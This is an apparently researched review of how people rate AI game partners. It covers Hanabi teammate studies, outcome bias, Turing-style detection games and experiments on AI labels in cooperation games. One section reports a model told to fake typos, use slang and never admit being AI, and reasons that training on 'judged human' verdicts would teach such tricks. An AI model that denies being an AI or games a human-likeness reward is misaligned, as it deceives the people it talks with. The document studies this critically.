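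In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 adults play three games with each of two agents without knowing which was which. The agents were SmartBot, which followed hand-written rules, and Other-Play, which had learned the game by reinforcement learning with a method meant to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but players favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about preference, trust, understanding and skill. Three players reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, yet all three rated their preference for SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

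Experienced players disliked Other-Play most, while novices rated the two agents about equally. After Other-Play failed to act on several hints, one participant said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." Some players reported a low mental workload with Other-Play because they had given up on working with it. A low workload usually counts in an agent's favour, so these ratings would be misleading without the players' comments.

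### 241 players and eight agents

The 2021 study compared only two agents, so it could not show which qualities players wanted. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight, including SmartBot, Other-Play and an agent that made random legal moves. The analysis covered 241 people, who each played four games with one agent and then four with another. The first game with each agent was practice and did not count. Participants earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score, so they had a financial reason to value a partner who helped them score.

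After each set of four games, participants rated their agreement with eight statements on a seven-point scale. Two covered how well they and the agent were playing. The other six covered teamwork, trust, predictability, whether each partner understood the other's intentions, and how well the team would do in future. Siu and colleagues added the scores for these six into a teamwork rating of up to 35 points. At the end, participants answered seven questions comparing the two agents, such as which they preferred and which was easier to work with.

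The researchers had also run games with agents alone to look for measurements that could predict the ratings. The table shows some of the correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The random agent played so badly that it inflated most of these correlations, so the last column is more useful for choosing between competent agents.

| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating | Without the random agent |
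|---|---|---|
| Score with the human partner | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Agent's score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Agent's score with separately trained versions of itself | not available | 0.23 |
| Agent's score with other kinds of agent | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of the agent's actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| How closely each action is linked to the partner's next one | 0.52 | 0.33 |
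| How often the agent discards a card it knows it could play | −0.45 | −0.20 |

Without the random agent, the score people achieved with their partner accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings (the squared correlation). The best measure, the link between consecutive actions, accounts for about 11%. Ratings fell when this link was either too weak or too strong.

Obvious blunders seem to matter more. Participants could press a button whenever they found the agent's last move questionable, which is a simple action-level rating. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent had played a card, the agent already had enough information to tell that the card would not fit. Agents other than Other-Play made this mistake in fewer than 0.5% of their moves in games with one another.

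### Could measurements replace ratings?

A developer who chose the agent that scored highest with other kinds of agent would have chosen a poor partner for people. Other-Play and a similar agent, Any-Play, scored highest, at about 16 points, but people gave both low teamwork ratings and scored less with them than with agents trained by off-belief learning, which avoids relying on private conventions. The off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, so players' dislike of Other-Play in 2021 was not a dislike of learned agents in general.

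The other measures could still be useful for choosing an agent, despite their weak correlations with individual ratings. Most of them give each agent a single value, so they cannot explain why two players rated the same agent differently. A measure could therefore rank the agents well by average rating and still correlate weakly with individual ratings. But only seven agents remain after the random agent is removed, and with so many measures, some could match the agents' ranking by luck. The significance tests use players' ratings as the data points, so they provide little assurance about a new agent.

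Developers could reasonably use these measurements to reject agents that make obvious blunders, then have people rate the rest. Simulated people might eventually take over more of this work. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) tests Hanabi agents with partners built from a large set of human games, but still lists direct tests of those partners with people as future work. Even if the simulated partners play like people, testing with them produces scores rather than opinions of the agent.

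Results from other games are mixed. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 287 people each catch moving targets alongside two of five agents. An agent that ignored what the person was doing had one of the best team scores, but people chose it in only 20% of its pairings when targets were scarce and 23% when they were plentiful. An agent that avoided the targets the person was chasing had a similar team score, and people chose it in 65% and 62% of its pairings. Objective measures such as scores and stolen targets predicted people's choices 62% of the time, compared with 81% to 84% for questionnaire ratings. But the same people filled in the questionnaires just before choosing, which gave those ratings an advantage.

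In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, the rule-based agent beat human teams in 13.3% of rounds and the agent trained only by reinforcement learning beat them in 1.1%, yet the 15 players rated the rule-based agent lower, even on skill. By contrast, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) found that scores and ratings agreed. Its agent got the highest team score among 119 participants and was rated higher for fluency and trust than one of the two agents it was compared with.

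### The order of partners

Players improve with practice, so a later partner may benefit from their better play. In the 2021 Hanabi study, scores rose from the first set of games to the second. Players also compare the second partner with the first, so a mediocre agent probably looks good after a random one.

Siu and colleagues balanced the order of the agents in 2021 and randomised it in 2025. Discarding the first game with each agent also helped, but participants still had four more games of experience when they played with the second agent. In the 2025 comparisons, participants judged agents roughly the same whether they played with them first or second.

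Mayer and colleagues handled order by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log(P(first preferred) / P(second preferred)) = b + r_first − r_second

Here b is the advantage an agent gets from being met first. If b were 0.4, about 60% of players would choose the first of two equally good agents. If half the players met the agents in the opposite order, each agent would win half the time overall.

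This balancing is impossible for a data flywheel's regular players, who always meet the old version first, so a fair comparison needs new players.

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two questionnaires, one measuring how cooperative a partner seemed and the other how much the pair felt like a team. They ran three studies with 409 participants in total, covering Hanabi, fact-checking with a chatbot, and a route planner for electric cars. In the Hanabi study, 94 students each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. On a six-point scale for cooperativeness, the students gave the human partner an average of 4.1, the rule-based agent 3.7 and the reinforcement learning agent 2.4.

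The researchers used four of the six possible orders, those in which the human partner came first or last. If equal numbers of students followed each order, every partner's average position was the same, so a steady drift in ratings would cancel out. But the human came first half the time and each agent only a quarter of the time, so if coming first added b points to a rating, it would widen the human's lead over each agent by b/4. This effect could explain the whole 0.4-point lead over the rule-based agent only if b were 1.6 points, which is implausibly large for a six-point scale.

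After playing but before rating, students learned whether each partner was human, which may have affected the comparison between agents and people. That knowledge cannot explain the gap between the two agents. Students also rated their own contribution to the team between 4.5 and 4.7 with all three partners, so those ratings are of little use for judging the partner. Attig and colleagues have not yet tested whether their questionnaires track objective performance.

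### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result provides no relevant information about the decision's quality. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but carried an 8% risk of death. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, even though the risk was the same in both versions.

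The bias also appeared when Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with a much larger sample of 692 people, each of whom saw only one result (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*). Success raised ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Among people who said that the result should not count, the effect was still 0.64 standard deviations, so telling raters to ignore the result probably won't remove the bias. The evidence is weaker for moral judgements, where *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm an earlier finding of outcome bias.

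However, it can be reasonable for raters to consider the result, which Baron and Hershey point out can give clues to what the decision-maker knew. A Hanabi agent sees its partner's cards, so a puzzling hint may turn out to have been wise. A correlation between scores and ratings is therefore not in itself evidence of bias.

### Trust after 21 games of chess

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) studied hand-and-brain chess, in which one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses a move with it. Twenty-one club players each played a full game with an AI partner and chose a role on every turn. They won 13 games, lost 4 and drew 4.

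Winners gave the partner an average trust score of 3.36 out of 6, and the other players gave it 2.44. With so few players, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.117), and its plausible range ran from 0.25 points lower to 2.10 points higher for winners. A study would need about 60 players, half of them winners, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Winners also gave higher scores for alignment, satisfaction and team cohesion. Only the difference in cohesion was significant (p = 0.025), and it would no longer be significant after a standard correction for testing four scores.

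Even a reliable difference would not prove bias, because better partners win more games and deserve more trust. The partner here was always the same chess program, Maia, set to a rating of 1500, the level of an intermediate club player. Its general strength was therefore fixed, but its usefulness could still vary. The participants' ratings ranged from 400 to 2200, and each faced an opponent near their own level, so Maia would be a great help to a player rated 400 and a burden to one rated 2200. Maia also makes human-like errors, so it may have played worse in some games than in others. One participant became wary after an early move "lost me my knight", which is a fair reason for distrust whatever the final result.

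### Separating luck from good play

Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning players to rate their partner's moves either as they happen or in a replay after the game. Both groups would answer the same question about moves chosen in the same way. The scores below are invented.

| When players rate the moves | Games won | Other games | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
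| After the result | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

Players in the top row do not know the result, so their 0.4-point difference can reflect better moves in the games they went on to win. The extra 0.6 points in the bottom row come from rating after the game, probably because of outcome bias. But a player who is far ahead can already guess the result, so researchers could use a chess engine to find level positions and compare only the moves made there.

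A stricter test would keep the decision the same and change only the outcome. Suppose a Hanabi agent plays a card that, given what it knows, has a 60% chance of fitting. All raters would see what the agent knew and watch the same recording up to that point. Half would then see the card fit, and half would see it fail. Any reliable difference between the two groups' ratings of the decision would be outcome bias. The button in the 2025 study cannot provide this test by itself, because players see whether a card fits as soon as the agent plays it.

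In a live game, asking early also reduces the risk of hearing mainly from players whose games went well. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) notes that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, so a questionnaire at the end would miss many of those who quit.

People who rate a move early can mark down a good one whose purpose becomes clear only later. Siu and colleagues cite move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, which observers first took for a mistake and later recognised as pivotal. A developer could collect ratings during play and then have experts review the moves that look much better or worse in hindsight. The experts would see what the agent knew when it moved, but not who won.

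## The Turing Game and other tests of whether players take an agent for human

Hanabi players rated how well an agent worked with them. Whether a player is human is a simpler question, because researchers know the answer and can check guesses against it, provided some of the players being judged are people. Alan Turing relied on this in 1950 when he proposed a test in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Several games have since let people play versions of this test for fun.

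### Two people and a chatbot

In the Turing Game, two people and one chatbot share a text chat, and each person tries to work out which of the other two is the machine. Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues launched it publicly at the Ars Electronica Festival in September 2024 and hope it will eventually help improve LLMs (*The Turing Game*, 2024). They published fuller results in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025).

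The game has no time limit. Each person can accuse one of the other two at any point, but only once, and the game ends when both have made an accusation. They win only if both accuse the chatbot, so each has a reason to help the other recognise them as human.

People won 76.1% of the games that ended in a win or a loss. Two people guessing at random would both be right 25% of the time. If the two decided independently, the win rate would be the square of each person's accuracy, so 76% would mean each was right about 87% of the time. This figure is rough because the two share a chat and can influence each other.

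The 76% win rate also leaves out unfinished games. People won 47.7% of all games, chatbots won 15.0%, and a person surrendered in 25.4%. The remaining 12% or so are unexplained. If players tended to surrender when they couldn't tell who was who, 76% is too high. Counting every surrender as a loss would lower it to 54%.

Lewandowski and colleagues do not give the total number of games. They call the number small in one place and mention a dataset with thousands of interactions in another. The most active player had played 79 games. The chatbots date from early 2025 at the latest, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

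The win rate rose with the length of the chat and levelled off at about 80% after two to three minutes, or 15 to 20 messages. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that a time limit would force players to guess. But players chose when to stop, so the lower win rate in short games may be partly due to hasty players and not only to too little evidence.

To give good judges more influence, the team scores each player's strength as

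S = (wins + 11) / (losses + 11)

counting roughly the last 100 games. A newcomer starts at 1. Each game then counts towards the chatbot's rating with a weight of

(S₁ − 1) × (S₂ − 1)

or zero if either player's strength is 1 or less. Older games gradually lose weight as well. Two players with 10 wins and 5 losses each give a game a weight of about 0.10, while two with 30 wins and 10 losses give it about 0.91. This weighting cut one chatbot's win rate from 24.7% to 11.7%. The choice of judges can therefore halve an agent's apparent human-likeness. However, the strong players earned their scores against the same three chatbots, so they may have learned to recognise those three rather than machines in general.

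The published results do not show how individual players changed with practice, and evidence from other tests is mixed. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that people who had played more games detected AI more accurately. Practice may explain this, but people who are good at a game also tend to keep playing it. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, point to a later test in which detection got worse over eight rounds. They suspect that players who spotted one model expected the next to behave the same way and were misled when it didn't. If so, regular players of a frequently updated game could judge each new agent poorly.

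### BotPrize: tagging opponents in a shooter

Long before LLMs, players of a shooter were judging whether their opponents were human. *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) introduced the BotPrize, a contest for programs that imitate human players of *Unreal Tournament 2004*. In the first two contests, each match had one judge, one bot and one other person. In 2010, as Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen explain in *Botprize 2010*, the organisers put several people and several bots in each match and had every person both play and judge. Players recorded their judgements with a special gun that replaced one of the usual weapons. Its two firing modes looked identical, but players used one on suspected bots and the other on suspected humans.

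In 2012, two bots shared the prize with humanness ratings of 52%, while human players averaged 40%, according to UT Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012). The average human player would therefore have failed a 50% pass mark. Judges may have relied on misleading cues. The comparison also favours the bots, because it sets the two best bots against the average person, and some people may well have scored above 52%.

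### Three questions, three answers

Developers can ask players whether an opponent is a bot, how human-like it is from 1 to 5, or which of several opponents is the most human-like. These questions can produce different results. In the June 2026 study *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, nine of 15 players picked the LLM-guided agent as the most human-like of three, but its average score for human-likeness was only 2.8 out of 5. The players knew they were facing AI, so they would have answered "Is this a bot?" the same way for all three agents.

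A forced choice suits a developer choosing between versions, because a player's general suspicion affects every version equally. But with only fifteen votes, the 95% confidence interval around 60% runs from about 36% to 80%, and the lead of nine votes to five over the agent trained only by reinforcement learning could easily be chance. The result for the rule-based agent is clearer, since only one player picked it.

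A score from 1 to 5 can show that all the candidates fall short, but the score depends on what players think a five looks like. The study suggests that people who know they are playing against AI may expect less. The 2.8 also lacks a human baseline, as do the answers to CivAgent's question about human-likeness.

Only one of the three questions, "Is this a bot?", has a correct answer for each opponent. However, a player may answer yes because of something the agent did or because they suspect everyone.

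### Telling bots from people, and readiness to say "bot"

Suppose players call an agent human 50% of the time. The agent is easy to spot if they call real people human 100% of the time, but if they call real people human only 60% of the time, the gap is 10 points. The other 40 points of the agent's shortfall from 100% reflect a suspicion that players also have of people.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two. Let H be the share of bots that players call bots, and F the share of real people that they call bots. Then

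ability = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. An ability of zero means players accuse people as often as they accuse bots. If players become more suspicious, H and F both rise, but under the theory's assumptions the difference between their z values stays the same. The figures below are invented.

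| Players | Agent called human | Real people called human | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 50% | 60% | 0.25 |
| More suspicious | 30% | 39% | 0.25 |
| Better at telling | 50% | 84% | 1.0 |

A developer who saw only the agent's figures would wrongly conclude that it seemed much less human to the second group than to the first, and equally human to the third.

In the online game "Human or Not?", players chatted with a stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. AI21 Labs found that, in the first two million conversations, players guessed correctly 73% of the time when their partner was a person and 60% of the time when it was a bot. H was therefore 60% and F was 27%, which gives an ability of 0.87. The same calculation for the BotPrize winners gives −0.30, which is worse than guessing.

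Showing players a bot and a person side by side removes most of the effect of suspicion, since they must pick one of them as the bot. It also makes the task easier. The theory predicts that players with an ability of 0.87 would be right 73% of the time when comparing two partners, but about 67% of the time when judging one at a time. Accuracy figures from the two formats are therefore not comparable.

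Rahimov and colleagues tested a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in both formats. In the simple version, each participant chatted with one partner for two minutes. In the enhanced version, each participant chatted with an AI and a person in separate windows for five minutes, and both humans earned a bonus for a correct answer.

| Instructions to the model | Correct, one chat | Correct, two chats |
|---|---|---|
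| No instruction to act human | 68.3% | 93.1% |
| Told to act human | 43.9% | 71.0% |

Rahimov and colleagues conclude that the richer test is harder for AI to pass. But the partner in the simple version was always an AI, so a participant who always answered "bot" would have scored 100%. Without human partners, F is unknown. If participants would have called about 17% of real people bots, the 43.9% and 71.0% in the second row would reflect the same ability. The experiment therefore can't show whether the extra time and the bonus made people better judges. Each figure also comes from only 29 to 41 participants.

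Human controls only work if they behave normally. According to Rahimov and colleagues, some players of "Human or Not?" pretended to be AI, which would have raised F. A bonus for being recognised as human, or a shared win as in the Turing Game, discourages this. Group games can supply controls without extra participants, because each person can both judge and be judged. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 LLMs judged each other in group discussions, and people still sometimes mistook current models for humans.

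*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) used a design that would also suit a strategy game. The researchers randomly assigned each of 109 participants a human or GPT-5 partner, and the instructions called both "partner". Participants paired with the AI waited for a random time, as if the system were looking for a person. After 50 rounds, participants rated how helpful and adaptable their partner was, then said whether it was human or AI and how confident they were. Because the identity question came last, it could not influence the other ratings.

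### What players respond to

In shooters, the cues are often physical. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) reports that bots are given away by pixel-perfect aim, near-instant reactions and collecting items without looking at them. Making a bot less precise can leave it too weak to pass for a competent player. In one study the paper cites, people judged bots more accurately from a third-person camera than from a first-person one, so developers who collect ratings from replays should use the same camera for all versions.

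Strategy games offer fewer physical cues. For the master's thesis *Human-like AI in Strategy Games* at Delft University of Technology, van Ham (2025) built a turn-based game with a rule-based agent and two types of agent trained by reinforcement learning. Twenty-seven people each finished three games against one type of agent. After each game, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements such as "The opponent played in a human-like way."

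Van Ham also measured how much each side attacked, managed its resources and explored. The trained agents were much closer to people in this respect. Their distances from the human pattern were 0.64 and 0.92, compared with 3.00 for the rule-based agent, on a measure that allows for how much people differ from one another. Yet closeness to human style did not predict the human-likeness ratings. Two other ratings did:

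human-likeness = constant + 0.594 × intelligence + 0.361 × fairness

The intelligence score combined how planned, challenging, adaptive and unpredictable the opponent seemed. At the same fairness rating, each extra point on the intelligence score predicted a human-likeness rating about 0.6 points higher. Together, intelligence and fairness explained about a third of the variation in human-likeness ratings.

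This is a correlation, and the same people gave all the ratings at the same time. A player who enjoyed the match may have rated the opponent higher on everything. The style measure also summarises a whole game, so it would miss finer habits that players might notice, such as how often an opponent attacked when it could. People attacked on 78% of their chances and the rule-based agent on 91%. Every opponent that players rated low on fairness had attacked more often than the human average, but players still rated most opponents that attacked this often as fair.

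Comments from players in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* are consistent with this. Besides adaptation to their own play, they mentioned varied tactics and picking up health when it was low.

If players judge human-likeness largely by intelligence, a developer who asks about both may collect nearly the same rating twice. An agent that imitates an average player's mistakes could also get a lower human-likeness rating even though it plays more like a human. Van Ham's results suggest this possibility, but the thesis included no human opponents, so it cannot show how players would have rated an average person.

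### Scoring behaviour without asking players

Computer models can find differences between people and bots that players may overlook. Świechowski and Ślęzak trained a neural network to tell the two apart in a tactical war game. Its F1 score was 0.92, where 1 means every case is found with no false alarms. An earlier system that used only numerical data, without spatial information, had scored 0.58. A classifier like this can show that an agent still behaves differently from people, but it can't show whether players care about the difference.

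In November 2026, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-Psych-Agent*, published a way to score an agent's individual choices. They took 25 psychological tasks, including games of risk and bargaining, and trained a separate neural network on people's choices in each. Given what has happened so far, the network estimates how likely a person would be to make each available choice. The agent's score is

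score = average of log P(agent's choice)

where P is the probability that the network gives to the choice the agent made. Cao and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that random choices get 0 and the average person gets 1. Across 23 tasks, agents with no memory of earlier rounds averaged 0.66, and agents with some form of memory averaged 0.89.

However, an agent can raise this score by being more repetitive than any person. Suppose people choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. A typical person's average score, using natural logarithms, is

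0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3 = −0.61

An agent that always chooses A scores log 0.7 = −0.36, which is higher. Cao and colleagues found this in a memory task where players say whether the current item matches an earlier one. An agent that always answered "no match" scored −0.249, compared with −0.458 for real people. In a two-stage choice task, one agent scored 1.25 on the rescaled measure, above the average person, yet it repeated its first choice 96% of the time, compared with about 50% for simulated people.

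A better measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the agent's probabilities with people's:

divergence = sum of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the agent's probability of making a choice and q is the human probability. The divergence is zero only when the agent makes each choice as often as people do. The agent that always picks A has a divergence of 0.36. By this measure, memory helped much less. It mainly made choices more predictable, and one of the four types of memory moved the agents further from human behaviour. Calculating the divergence requires the agent's probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide.

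Computed measures are easy to repeat and, unlike human raters, aren't affected by suspicion or fatigue. But no players rated Cao and colleagues' agents, so we don't know whether agents with better scores would seem more human, and Van Ham's finding about playing style is a reason to doubt it.

### When seeming human becomes the training target

Training an agent on such judgements is an old idea. *A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots* (Hingston, 2010) described a bot designed to use feedback during play to learn to appear more human. But none of the LLM tests above trained an agent on its players' verdicts over repeated rounds, so we have to infer the likely effects from separate findings.

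Rahimov and colleagues showed that surface cues can change the verdict. They instructed the model to make occasional typos, hesitate, use slang and never admit to being AI. This cut correct identification by 24 points in the single chat and 22 points in the side-by-side test, although the underlying model was the same. Rewarding an agent for being judged "human" would probably teach it similar tricks, because they are easier to learn than good judgement. In a strategy game, the agent might pause before its moves, make small deliberate blunders or send chatty messages.

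AI21 Labs reports that players of "Human or Not?" also shared their strategies on Reddit and Twitter. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a game that collected 2,968 judgements of speech from 397 people, gives points for accuracy and ranks players on a public leaderboard. These rewards encourage players to judge carefully, but also give them a reason to look for tells.

If both processes happen together, old ratings can become misleading. In the invented example below, players at first take typos as a sign that a player is human. After training, agents make more typos, and players learn to distrust that sign.

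| When players judged | Messages with typos called human | Messages without typos called human |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 45% |
| After players catch on | 40% | 55% |
| Both periods pooled equally | 50% | 50% |

A reward model trained on the first row would still reward the agent for typos after players had started to see them as a sign of an AI. A model trained on the pooled data would learn that typos make no difference, which was never true. The reward models for Meta's AI characters also went out of date, but in that case the chatbot's replies and the annotators' questions had changed, whereas here the training itself would change how players judge.

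Including new human controls in every round would help a developer detect this. If the agent and real people both receive fewer "human" verdicts, players have become more suspicious, but if only the agent does, they have probably learned its habits. Recording how many games each rater has played would also help.

Computed scores can also be flawed training targets. Cao and colleagues suggest training agents on their models of human choice but have not tried it. If a developer rewarded an agent with the average log probability, the formula implies that the agent would do best on any single decision by always making the most common human choice. Penalising the divergence instead would reward the agent for varying its choices as people do, but only as far as the model of human behaviour is accurate in the situations the agent creates.

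## Experiments on telling players that the other side is an AI

If a developer tells players which opponents are AI, the players' ratings may reflect that label as well as the agent's behavior. To measure the label's effect, researchers have to change the label while keeping the opponent the same.

### True and false labels in the prisoner's dilemma

The best-known experiment of this kind predates LLM agents. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports on 698 people who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each gets three points if both cooperate and one if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets five and the other gets none. Defecting therefore earns more points in any single round,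 but two players who keep cooperating score higher than two who keep defecting.

Each participant played at least 50 rounds with either another person or a bot. The bot ran a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The researchers told about half the participants the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite, which produced four groups:

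| | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was human | 170 people | 180 people |
| Partner was a bot | 160 people | 188 people |

Comparing the columns gives the effect of the label, because both columns contain both kinds of partner, and comparing the rows gives the effect of the partner's behaviour. The researchers could not have separated these effects with only the two groups that were told the truth.

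Averaged over both labels, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, mainly because cooperation between people declined over the game while cooperation with bots stayed steady. But people cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot, whether or not it was one. Disclosing that the partner was a bot reduced cooperation with it by about ten percentage points, so a disclosed bot drew less cooperation than a human partner known to be human. The disclosed bot caught up late in the game only because cooperation between people had fallen so far.

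The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even after the researchers accounted for how often the partner had cooperated so far. So people responded less generously to the same opening moves when they thought a bot had made them.

The gap lasted through all 50 rounds, although players had plenty of time to see that the bot rewarded cooperation. The researchers told another 190 people that they were playing a bot and that people tend to do better if they treat it like a human. These people behaved much like those who had not received this advice. Telling raters to judge an AI's moves as if a person had made them might work no better, although this experiment collected no ratings.

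### What players expect of an LLM

In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea with an LLM. Thirty people aged 18 to 29 each played three sets of 50 rounds against GPT-4 Turbo, but were told that they were playing a human in one set, a rule-based program in another and an LLM in the third. They cooperated in 54.0% of rounds with the "human", 47.5% with the "rule-based program" and 47.7% with the "LLM". They also took 14% longer to decide with the "human" than with the "LLM".

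The effect is in the same direction as in the 2019 result, but the evidence is weaker. Cooperation differed between the human label and each of the two AI labels (p = 0.026 and 0.029), but neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. Men accounted for most of the gap, cooperating 58% of the time with the "human" and 42% with the "rule-based" program. Judging from the published averages, women cooperated slightly more with the "rule-based" program (53%) than with the "human" (about 50%). The sample had only 15 people of each sex, so these patterns may not hold in a larger one.

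An AI label can also make players expect a stronger opponent. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a number-guessing contest. Each of three players picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. If the average is 50, the target is 33. But if everyone works this out and picks 33, the target falls to 22, and so on down to zero. A low choice suggests that a player expects the others to reason through many steps.

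Participants chose 29 on average against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the eleven people who chose zero against the LLMs, six said they expected the models to reason their way to zero. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and splitting the prize.

Both expectations were wrong, because ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 each picked 50. Any number below 50 would have beaten them, so overestimating the models did not hurt participants' results, and winning would not have revealed the mistake to them.

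The order of play may explain part of the result, because everyone played against people first and could have worked out the game before facing the LLMs. In three of the four sessions, students had already played several versions of the contest before the relevant version against people. In those sessions, the difference in average choice shrank from six points to four and was no longer significant. Students still chose zero about three times as often against LLMs, but that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The students played in April 2024, and people may expect more of LLMs now.

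### Equal cooperation for different reasons

Players can cooperate with different kinds of partner at similar rates but have different attitudes to them. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024) reports an experiment in which 402 people in the UK played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a series of partners labelled as humans or AI bots. Most partners were also labelled as male, female, non-binary or having no gender. The computer chose every partner's move at random, so real differences in partners' behaviour could not affect the comparison. Before learning the result, participants predicted what their partner would do.

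Players cooperated with 52% of "humans" and 49% of "bots", not a significant difference. But their predictions of the partner's move showed why they defected. Players who expected the partner to defect may have been protecting themselves, while those who expected cooperation and defected anyway were exploiting the partner. Exploitation made up 29.5% of defections against "humans" and 40.6% against "bots", or about 14% and 21% of all decisions. Most of this difference would not appear in game logs that recorded only the moves.

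Bazazi and colleagues conclude that giving an AI a gender can increase cooperation with it, because earlier studies with genderless AI found larger gaps between cooperation with humans and with AI. That comparison is indirect, and the studies differed in other ways too. The effect of gender is much clearer. Participants cooperated with 58.6% of female-labelled partners and 39.7% of male-labelled ones, a gap about six times as large as the one between humans and bots. If players infer a gender from the name, a developer who hides an agent behind a human username could replace a bias about AI with a larger one about gender.

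### A group game in which the label made no difference

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut found that an AI label did not reduce cooperation in groups, though they had expected it to (*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, January 2026, revised in August). They put 236 people into groups of three and added a bot to each group as a fourth member. Half the groups were told the bot was an AI, and the others believed it was human.

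In each of ten rounds, every member received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four members. Each token contributed therefore returned 0.375 tokens to the contributor and 1.5 to the group as a whole. Players saw the group's total after each round, but not how much each member had contributed.

Contributions in the two conditions differed by 0.4 tokens. The 90% confidence interval ran from 3.75 tokens lower with the AI label to 2.95 higher, so the researchers could rule out an effect of more than five tokens in either direction. This is stronger evidence that the label had little effect than a nonsignificant difference alone would be. However, the researchers chose the five-token limit after registering their plan, and their test treated members of the same group as independent, which probably makes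 the interval too narrow.

The main limitation is that the bot may hardly have mattered to the players. As the fourth member of each group, it contributed all 100 tokens in some groups, matched the previous average in others, and contributed nothing in the rest. Players' contributions did not differ significantly between these groups either. If players didn't respond detectably to whether the bot gave 100 tokens or none, they had little reason to respond to its label.

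### What could reconcile the results

Much of the contrast with the two-player games probably arises because players here see only a group total, so they cannot blame anyone in particular. In a two-player game, a player can blame a partner who defects, and the label may affect how harshly. Mutzner and colleagues give the same explanation and add that the human majority in each group may have contributed. They cite an experiment by Makovi and colleagues (2025) in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines. Nobody has yet varied both factors in the same game, so their relative importance is unknown.

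Imprecision also explains some of the disagreement. The p-value of Bazazi and colleagues' three-point difference implies a 95% confidence interval from about one point in the opposite direction to about seven points. Their result is compatible with both no effect and the six-point gap that Jiang and colleagues found, though less so with the ten-point gap from 2019.

The games also depend on different beliefs about AI. Players told that they face an AI could be readier to exploit it if they think it has no feelings to hurt, or could play more cautiously if they expect it to reason carefully. Developers can't correct for these effects by subtracting a single "AI penalty".

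A strategy game in which players see each other's moves resembles the two-player experiments more than the group one. For example, Egypt's player knows that Rome refused a research agreement and can hold it against Rome. The AI label may have less effect on actions that other players cannot trace, such as a small contribution to a joint war.

### Ratings are a separate question

All the results so far concern how people acted, and there is less evidence on how they rate an AI's moves. A player might exploit an AI but still rate its moves fairly, or cooperate with it but mark it down.

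Mutzner and colleagues asked participants afterwards how fair, trustworthy and cooperative their teammates had been. The answers did not differ significantly between the labels. But the questions covered all three teammates together, and only one was a bot. If people had rated the bot 0.6 points lower and the others the same, the average would have fallen by 0.2.

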